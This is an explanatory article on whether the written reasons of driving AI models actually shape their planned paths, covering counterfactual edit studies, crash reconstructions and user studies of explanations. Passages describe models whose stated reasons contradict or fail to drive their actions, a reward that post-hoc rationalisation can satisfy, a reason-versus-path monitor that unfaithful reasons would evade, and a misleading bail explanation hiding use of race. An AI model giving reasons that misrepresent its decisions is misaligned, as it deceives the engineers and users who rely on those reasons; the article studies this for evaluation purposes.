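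People labelled or checked about a tenth of the data, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure. Nvidia also used GPT-5 to grade the labels, and its grades matched human grades 92% of the time. The procedure should produce more sensible reasons than free-form writing, but the labeller still has to guess why the driver acted.

### Reported gains in driving

The second version of Nvidia's paper compares Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same clips to plan paths without writing reasons. Each model proposed six paths per scene, and Nvidia measured the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. In difficult scenes, writing reasons reduced this error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which Nvidia reports as a 12% improvement. In more ordinary scenes, it fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, or about 5%.

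Nvidia also tested the models in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, and the share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%. Nvidia presents the second drop as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to less than one scenario, and the margins of error were two to three percentage points. Nvidia also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but doesn't say how far.

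### A reward for agreement

A model trained on these examples can still plan a path that contradicts its written reasons. In one scene, an early version wrote that the car would accelerate after stopping, then planned a path in which the car stopped and never started again. Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several reasons and paths for the same scene and training favours those with the highest rewards.

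For one reward, a large language model compares the reason with the label and grades it from 0 to 5. A second reward depends on whether the reason agrees with the path. A program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended action from the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. A third reward penalises unsafe paths. The table shows the effect on a small version of the model.

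| Training | Path error | Grade of reasons | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasons and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded its driving model only for its written reasons, the reasons got better grades but matched the driving less often. When it also rewarded agreement between the reasons and the driving, agreement ended up 37% higher than before reinforcement learning.

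However, a reason that agrees with the path isn't necessarily faithful. Suppose a network chooses its path from the images alone and writes a sentence that fits the path. It would earn the full reward for agreement, even though deleting the sentence wouldn't change the path. This can happen even if the network writes the reason first, because it can predict from the images which path it will choose. To find out whether the path depends on the reason, researchers have to change the reason while keeping the images the same.

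### Changing the reason and keeping the scene

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA writes its path as a series of tokens that follow the reason. ORION's planner receives an internal summary from the language model, not the text. The team had to leave out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't receive the written reasons at all.

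They altered each model's own reason in five ways:

- Falsify: a language model rewrites the decision so that it is wrong for the scene.
- Negate: a fixed template contradicts the decision.
- Swap: a decision from another scene replaces the original.
- Delete: the reason is empty.
- Filler: meaningless tokens of the same length replace the reason.

For example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became the same sentence with left and right swapped. A car that followed the new sentence would steer towards the truck.

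A network may react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. As a control, Manalu and colleagues also gave each model a paraphrase of its reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For scene $s$ and edit $T$, the paired effect is

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\bigl(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr) - D\bigl(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr)$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model plans from its own reason, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If a falsified reason moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the false content is 0.2 metres.

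They also measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked the cameras, for comparison with the other effects. The table gives the average results in metres. DriveLM has 799 test scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV, an Nvidia dataset, has 349.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Falsify | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
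| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Missing or meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than false text did. On DriveLM, deleting AutoVLA's reason had 19% of the effect of blanking its cameras, while swapping in a decision from another scene had 0.5%. A falsified reason moved ORION's path slightly less than a paraphrase did. The meaning of the reason evidently has little influence on these two models. Some of the effect of deletion may be an artefact, because an empty reason may be unfamiliar to the network, just as a passage with its key words cut out is unfamiliar to a search ranker.

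Falsifying Alpamayo-R1's written reasons changed its driving, with an effect 15% as large as the camera's, but swapping or negating them hardly changed it. All three changes affected Alpamayo-1.5's driving, with effects between 14% and 19% as large as the camera's.

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasons and driving as weak, even for Alpamayo-1.5, because no edit had even a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a model with blank cameras can't see the road. The falsified reasons moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane, so the meaning of the reason clearly affects this model's driving. But $D$ measures only how far the path moved, and the path may not have moved in the direction that the edited reason gave.

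Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's written reason barely changed its path, but replacing the reason with a false one changed the path a lot. The decoder probably produces much the same path from the images alone as it does with the original reason, whereas a false reason conflicts with the images and changes the path. An engineer who tested only deletion would wrongly conclude that the model's reasons don't affect its path. Ablation can mislead in the same way in search. If two passages both contain the date an answer needs, removing either one alone has no measured effect.

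### Erasing the object that the reason cites

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depend on the images. They erased the object a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, and its shadow and reflections from every camera frame, then ran the model again. They checked the edited frames by hand and ended up with 157 cited objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

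None of the new reasons cited the erased object, so the models weren't repeating stock phrases regardless of the scene. But the planned path didn't always change with the reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it planned almost the same path. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such conflicts but don't count them, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

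### Stated direction and planned path

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that requires no edits. They took the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, and recorded which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-R1's path did so in 59 of 121 scenes (49%) and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155 (46%), both no better than chance.

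AutoVLA's reasons therefore describe its path well but hardly influence it. The reasons and the path may both follow from the driving instruction AutoVLA receives as input, much as the driver's braking caused both the slowing and the dashboard light in the example of causal confusion. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons, by contrast, influence its path but describe the path's direction badly.

The direction test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their reasons often describe a nudge within the lane, which moves the car less than about a metre. If the road bends right, a car that nudges left will still end up to the right of where it was heading. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions. A fairer test would measure the path relative to the centre of the lane.

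### What reinforcement learning changed

According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models have the same design and differ only in their final training. The Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained only on labelled examples, although Nvidia's paper on the model also describes reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with both methods.

After reinforcement learning, swapping the reason had about seven times as large an effect on the path (0.475 metres against 0.070), and negating it had about six times as large an effect. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the path depend more on the content of the reason, but it did not make the stated direction more accurate.

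The comparison doesn't show that the agreement reward caused either result. Manalu and colleagues don't state which rewards Nvidia used for Alpamayo-1.5, and a reward for accurate paths alone might also teach a model to use its reasons. Even if Nvidia did use the agreement reward, 46% doesn't contradict the agreement of 0.85 in Nvidia's own paper, because the 0.85 came from a smaller model and a different check, which also counted scenes where the car kept straight on. To isolate the reward's effect, Nvidia would have to train two models that differ only in that reward and run the same edits on both. The results also may not hold for Alpamayo 2 Super, a newer model in the family that wasn't among the four tested.

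### Training models without reasons or images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) collected about 50,000 driving scenes and had GPT-4.1 write reasons for what the human driver did. They then trained several copies of a vision-language model, each with different information, and tested them on 14 types of scenario.

The table gives scores out of 100 for plans three seconds ahead. The first score compares the plan with a human driver's path, and the second comes from a simulation in which the model's plan moves the car. "Motion data" includes the car's speed, its recent positions and its route.

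| Information used | Compared with human path | In simulation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and motion data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Motion data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasons | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Training the model to write reasons had almost no effect on its scores. Removing the images also had almost no effect, but removing the motion data lowered the scores sharply. Song and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is a by-product of training and that the models plan by extending the car's recent motion.

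The result for the blind model also shows that this test is easy to do well on. Over three seconds, a car usually continues much as before, so a model can score well without noticing a red light. If seeing the road doesn't improve the score much, written reasons can't either. Nvidia found its largest gain in difficult scenes, where assuming that the car will continue its recent motion is more likely to fail.

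Manalu and colleagues correctly object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one model's path depends on its own reason. But Song and colleagues also tested this directly, by replacing the decision in a trained model's reason with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores barely changed, falling from 92.56 to 92.39 and from 92.38 to 92.17.

In their most striking test, they instead altered the motion data, mirroring the car's recent sideways movement so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. This made the planned path switch sides too, but in every output they inspected, the model still wrote a correct reason for going left while planning a path to the right.

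They also added a small sideways component, a tenth of the car's speed, to the recorded velocity. The end of the path moved by an average of 5.89 metres, about twice as far as the false velocity alone would have carried the car. GPT-4o, a much larger model that they hadn't trained for driving, moved its path by 2.55 metres in the same test, so larger models can rely on motion data too.

### Useful reasons and faithful ones

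Nvidia's results and those of Song and colleagues partly answer different questions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues distinguish these questions in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026). They call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and point out that it can do so without being faithful.

Foutter and colleagues compared two Alpamayo models, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. A human annotator judged whether the models' written reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. They then checked which model's path was closer to the human driver's. Sideways errors shrank most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer model's reason. But the paths often improved when the reason was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between the reasons and the driving inconclusive,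 which is fair because the 200 scenes were divided into several small groups.

Their proposed remedy is a second model, Pinocchio, that checks the reasoning for contradictions during training. The driving model has to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. Pinocchio estimates the probability $c$ that two of these steps are consistent, for five pairs:

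- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

Reinforcement learning then maximises

$$-\text{path error} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \lambda \log c$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much each pair counts. With $\lambda = 1$, a pair that Pinocchio considers 90% likely to be consistent costs about 0.1, and one it considers 10% likely costs 2.3. Nvidia's agreement reward checks only whether the path matches the text. Pinocchio would also penalise a model that correctly wrote "stop" and stopped, but gave a red light as the reason when the light was green.

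On about 20,000 German scenes, 27.7% of the outputs passed all the checks before reinforcement learning. Training for path accuracy alone raised this to 43.4%, and adding a reward similar to Nvidia's for matching expert reasons raised it to 57.5%. With Pinocchio it was 61.4%, but the path error was slightly larger than with accuracy training alone (4.32 metres against 4.17).

These percentages come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model whose verdicts Foutter and colleagues had used to train Pinocchio. The driving model may therefore have learned what Gemini accepts. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with people on four of the five pairs about as well as people agreed with one another. Its verdicts therefore aren't arbitrary, but they are still judgements of whether the text looks consistent.

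Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing every check doesn't make reasoning faithful. Under their strict definition, reasoning is faithful only if changing the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" produces a right turn, whatever the images show. Manalu and colleagues' edits come close to this test, but nobody has yet reported results from applying them to the model trained with Pinocchio.

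The researchers expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three, and both models failed in over 90% of the scenes.

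### Better driving from unfaithful reasons

Developers can reply that written reasons are worth having even if they aren't faithful. To write "yield to the cyclist" in the right scenes, a network has to represent the cyclist somewhere in its activations, and the trajectory decoder can use that representation too. Training on reasons could therefore improve the driving even if the decoder ignored every sentence. In the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Nvidia researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a support during training. They also warn that a reason can look like the basis for an action that a separate planner produced.

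The developers' argument is sound, and Nvidia's gains in difficult scenes support it. The evidence is poor for the stronger claim that models which reason better also drive better. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions about what affects a car's behaviour. A typical scene has a green light that lets the car proceed, a pedestrian who would matter only if they stepped into the road, and a parked van that doesn't matter. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four of the 13 did worse than chance.

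Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths when the researchers changed the scene in words, for example by supposing that the light had been red. Most of them either changed their path too much or kept the original one. The researchers tested so few models, which also differ in many other ways, that they could have missed a modest link between reasoning and driving. But a developer can't cite a model's good answers as evidence that it will drive well.

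Unfaithful reasons also limit two of the advantages Nvidia lists for written reasoning, readable explanations and safety monitoring. A monitor could compare each reason with the planned path and catch a car that writes "yield" while accelerating, even if the reasons were unfaithful. But it would miss a car that wrote "slowing for the pedestrian" and slowed only because it had already been slowing, since the reason would match the path. That car might fail to stop for the next pedestrian, and an engineer who trusted its explanation would have no reason to look for the fault.

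If reasons help only during training, a car could stop writing them while driving. In Nvidia's speed test, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to plan a path, and writing the reason took 70 of those. Tang and colleagues describe systems that learn from written reasoning and then drive without it. Alpamayo-1.5 may be able to do this, because deleting its reason changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. Its developers would have to check whether this is also true in rare and dangerous scenes, where they most expect the reasons to help.

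## Explaining a crash from recorded data

After a crash, investigators can compare a car's behaviour with the data it recorded at the time. A full reconstruction has four steps. Investigators first put the logs on one clock, because the cameras, the airbag module and the driving computer may each keep their own time. At 44 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second, so a one-second error could make it look as if the car detected a pedestrian 20 metres later than it did. Investigators can align the logs using an event that every device recorded, such as the impact. They then work out what the system detected, predicted and planned at each moment. Next, they replay the recorded sensor data through the same software. Finally, they change one factor in a simulation and check whether the crash still happens.

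### The Tempe crash in seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system made by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The SUV was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the system's own data. In the table, "lidar" refers to a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

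| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | No path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as below) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
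| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way; SUV plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; too late to steer around her; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; SUV plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system took 4.4 seconds to predict a collision, mainly because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It then predicted the object's path from the new classification alone. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. After each change, the software therefore treated the woman walking across the road as standing still or moving along the next lane.

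Several other design choices delayed the braking or ruled it out:

- The system did not expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk to cross. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.
- In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when this second began.
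- Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. If a crash was unavoidable within these limits, the system did not brake hard to soften it.
- Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. The SUV was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, and about 22 metres from it when the emergency began. The police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

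| Braking starts | Strength of braking | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds before impact | Within Uber's limits | Hits her at 30 to 35 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 0.92 g at once | Stops 1.5 metres short |
| 2.5 seconds before impact | Within Uber's limits | Stops 6 metres short |

Braking 1.2 seconds before impact instead of waiting would have made only a modest difference under Uber's limits. Without the limits, the SUV might barely have stopped in time, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left enough time to stop even with the limits. Discarding the tracking history was therefore probably the most harmful of these choices.

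This explains the software's behaviour, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor safety management contributed. The operator had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The pedestrian becomes visible on video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much farther than the footage suggests.

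### Two simulations of the same crash

Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The SUV avoided her in 17 of 20 simulated runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so real results might have been worse. The simulation is still good evidence that switching off Volvo's system mattered.

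Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But this version kept the tracking history, no longer waited a second before braking, let braking build up faster and included other changes, so the test can't show which change would have prevented the crash. A cleaner test would rerun the old software, changed only to keep the tracking history.

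Uber also supplied the data and the playback that the NTSB used for its timeline. The investigators compared Uber's figures for the SUV's motion with those from Volvo's modules and found them consistent. They had to rely on Uber's logs for the classifications because Volvo's driver-assistance systems were off and had recorded nothing about their operation.

### What the modular design made readable

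The investigators could build this timeline because the system was modular and logged what passed between its modules. Engineers could also read the rules that connected the modules, so they could explain why a change from "vehicle" to "other" made the system treat a moving person as stationary.

The log does not show why the system made these classifications. The NTSB attributes both the wrong classifications and the wrong predictions to the lack of a crosswalk, since the system was not designed to account for jaywalkers. This explains the predictions well, but it is less clear why it would make a classifier alternate between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Finding out would require tests on the classifier, such as removing the bicycle from the sensor data.

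### Replaying an end-to-end model

If an end-to-end model had been driving in Tempe, its log might have contained only the sensor data, the planned trajectories and the network's activations. Investigators could see when the woman came into view and when the planned trajectory first changed, but they would find no readable classification in between. A reasoning trace would be easier to read, but it might not have influenced the trajectory.

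Investigators could still learn a lot by replaying the recorded inputs through the same software. They would first check that it produced the logged trajectory. A model like Alpamayo-R1 starts each plan from random numbers, so they would also need those numbers, or would have to run the model many times to see how often it plans to brake.

They could then erase the woman from the sensor data to test whether she had affected the planned trajectory. In other runs, they could remove only the bicycle, add a crosswalk or turn night into day. If the model braked for her only when the bicycle was removed, investigators would have found a specific weakness and could look for it in other scenes. However, the model may react to traces of editing in any altered image.

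The recording also stops being valid once the simulated car behaves differently. If it brakes two seconds earlier, its cameras will be in different positions from the real car's from then on, so a simulator has to generate the images, and simulator errors can change the result. Replay can show which changes would have made the car brake, but it may not identify a rule that engineers can correct, such as the one that discarded the tracking history.

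Investigators can answer some questions about a crash from recorded data, without access to the model. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in the Katy area of Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB's preliminary report found that the driver had overridden the car's Full Self-Driving software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and had reached more than 70 mph, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). The record of the pedal was enough to suggest that the software wasn't to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026), though it can't show why the driver pressed it.

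### Ford's BlueCruise

On 31 March 2026 the NTSB adopted its report on two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In both, a Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles on a highway at night. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. The cars recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes much of this to Ford's design. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. The cars were travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. Like Uber, Ford had reduced false alarms at the risk of ignoring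 real hazards.

Emergency braking is a separate system without this restriction, but it requires high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence at high speed, at night, with a stationary vehicle ahead. The NTSB agreed that these conditions were probably beyond the system's capabilities. This explanation is plausible, but it describes the general capabilities of such systems and does not show what the sensors registered in these two crashes.

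Ford's spokesperson pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the criticism was of how Ford had designed the system. The NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes.

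Gaps in the recordings left other questions unanswered. The Philadelphia driver was going 72 mph through a work zone where the limit had dropped from 55 to 45. An optional feature keeps the set speed within 20 mph of the limit that the car detects. The feature may have been off, or it may have been using the old limit, which would have allowed up to 75 mph. The recorded data doesn't show which, because Ford designed the car's recorders to store neither the feature's status nor the detected limit.

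### Waymo's driverless cars

Driverless cars can also leave a record of messages to remote staff. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and sent a remote agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The wrong answer is the obvious explanation, and Waymo could test it by replaying the scene with the answer "Yes" to see whether the car waits. Waymo would still have to explain why the car needed an agent's answer and why that answer outweighed what the car's cameras showed.

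Eleven days later, another Waymo car hit a child who had run out from between vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, Thubron reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This counterfactual replaces the software with a human driver, so it doesn't explain why the software acted as it did. It also depends on the human reaction time used in the model. The NTSB's investigations of both incidents were still open in March 2026.

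### What companies must record and report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from October 2026. A Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street, and the truck's trailer hit the car. The report describes how both vehicles moved and records that the car stopped to yield, but it includes no data on what the car detected or predicted.

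Outsiders can still find patterns in these reports. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The article concludes, largely from Waymo's own descriptions, that the company probably could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes.

No federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record data on their operation. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require records of whether such a system was available and switched on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. Its summary of this proposal doesn't mention detected objects or predicted paths.

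UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre. For some events the log must include a reason, but only as a category, such as "system failure" for a request to take over. The EU requires new cars to have event data recorders, which store values such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. It also has further recording and reporting rules for automated vehicles. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents and lets ministers require companies to collect and share data, but leaves the details to regulations.

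None of these rules requires a car to record why it chose a particular path. For the Tempe crash, a log limited to the events in the UN regulation would have shown that Uber's system was on and when the operator took over, but not how the system's classifications changed.

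## What explanations do to users, drivers and passengers

Crash investigators can spend months on an explanation and check it against recorded data. A passenger, or someone scrolling through a feed, usually gets one sentence and has no means of checking it. Experiments on how such sentences affect people measure quite different outcomes:

| Outcome | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|
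| Satisfaction | People rate the explanation |
| Trust | People rate the system, or state whether they would rely on it |
| Correct prediction | People guess what the system did, and researchers compare the guesses with its real output |
| Better decisions | People drive, choose or accept advice, and researchers measure the result |
| Sense of control | People rate how much influence they feel they have |

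An explanation can improve one outcome for users, drivers or passengers and leave others unchanged or worse. Satisfaction, trust and a sense of control are subjective, so an explanation can raise all three even if it misrepresents how the system made its decision. Studies are also hard to compare because, as Li and colleagues note, the field lacks standard scales.

### Recommendations

In 2000, Herlocker and colleagues ran the best-known early study of ways to explain recommendations, using the film site MovieLens. The most compelling explanation was a chart of similar users' ratings, which accurately reflected how that kind of recommender works. A compelling explanation makes people want to accept a recommendation, but they may accept a bad one as readily as a good one.

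Recent trials often test text from language models. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes a trial by Lubos and colleagues in which 97 people rated such text higher for trust and satisfaction than template sentences, because it was more fluent and gave more context. A language model could achieve this without any information about why the recommender chose the item. In a study of 94 people by Silva and colleagues, personalised film explanations from ChatGPT seemed more effective than generic ones when the recommendations were less relevant. Ratings of perceived effectiveness can't show whether the text helped people see that a film wouldn't suit them or made a poor suggestion look better.

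Honest explanations can reduce trust. Sun and colleagues studied 341 users of a system that recommended fitness plans. The users trusted the recommendations less when the explanation revealed that the system drew on their friends' social media activity. A company that chose its explanations by trust ratings alone would leave out this activity, even when it had decided the recommendation.

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, used a recommender whose calculations people can read, and had a language model describe those calculations in words. Their 326 participants rated the explanations for transparency, effectiveness, persuasion, trust and satisfaction, so even transparency was measured by opinion. Because the recommender was readable, the researchers could also have asked participants which film it would score higher and checked their answers.

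People who believe they understand a recommendation may be wrong. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) asks participants whether an explanation helped them understand why a film was recommended to them. For some explanations, the researchers barred the language model from including true information about the user's preferences or the recommender, because earlier work had found that explanations can persuade people without being factual.

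Li and colleagues report that letting users adjust a recommender's weights can improve its recommendations, but that users may still not understand how the recommender works.

### Search results

Explanations in search have had less attention. Zhang and colleagues complain that research on explainability has overlooked the explanations that traditional search engines give.

The word attributions that Chowdhury and colleagues tested helped people predict a ranker's order, but searchers want to find the best page. If a ranker gives too much credit for exact matches, someone who has learned to predict it will pick the same bad pages. A test of usefulness would mix good rankings with bad ones and measure whether people with explanations skip more of the useless results than people without them.

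### Accepting wrong outputs because they come with a reason

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. An explanation can encourage this because it looks like evidence for the output. A study has to include wrong outputs to measure the effect, because if the system is always right, participants who accept everything will seem to have the best judgement.

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which a model used race and gender to make bail decisions, but a misleading explanation attributed the decisions to acceptable factors such as previous time in jail. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model with this explanation than with none, although its decisions were the same. The effect is very large, but the exact ratio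 is uncertain with so few participants.

Labarta and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. The 139 participants, many of them students, saw a photograph, its correct label and one explanation of an image classifier's output. They had to judge whether the classifier was right without seeing the output itself. The classifier was right half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Five of the six types of explanation were heat maps, including one from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through the network layer by layer. The sixth listed the classifier's confidence scores for its top three answers.

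| Explanation | Judged right when it was right | Judged right when it was wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75% | 36% | 70% |
| GradCAM | 78% | 58% | 60% |
| LRP | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| SHAP | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| LIME | 59% | 50% | 55% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% | 53% |

In one study, GradCAM made people trust the classifier and SHAP made them suspicious of it, largely regardless of whether it was right. GradCAM maps probably tended to cover the object in the picture, which looks reassuring even if the classifier has mislabeled the object. Showing people three numbers worked better than showing them any of the heat maps. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the weaker maps helped at all.

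People also respond to explanations that contain no real information. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which such placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. People often miss false details too. In Balloccu and colleagues' survey, most people did not notice the invented links.

Some designs seem to reduce over-reliance. The developers of LIME showed people a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Significantly fewer people trusted it after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. An explanation can therefore lower undeserved trust, provided it exposes the fault and people recognise it as one. Lakkaraju and Bastani recommend explanations that people can explore and question, but Zhang and colleagues report that most are still static. The general evidence is mixed. *What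 Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which explanations reduced over-reliance and another in which they increased it.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

A driving simulator can measure decisions more directly than ratings do, because it can record what drivers do after hearing an explanation. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a simulator for about half an hour. The car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking" (a "how" message), a quarter heard "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), a quarter heard both facts in one sentence, and the rest heard nothing.

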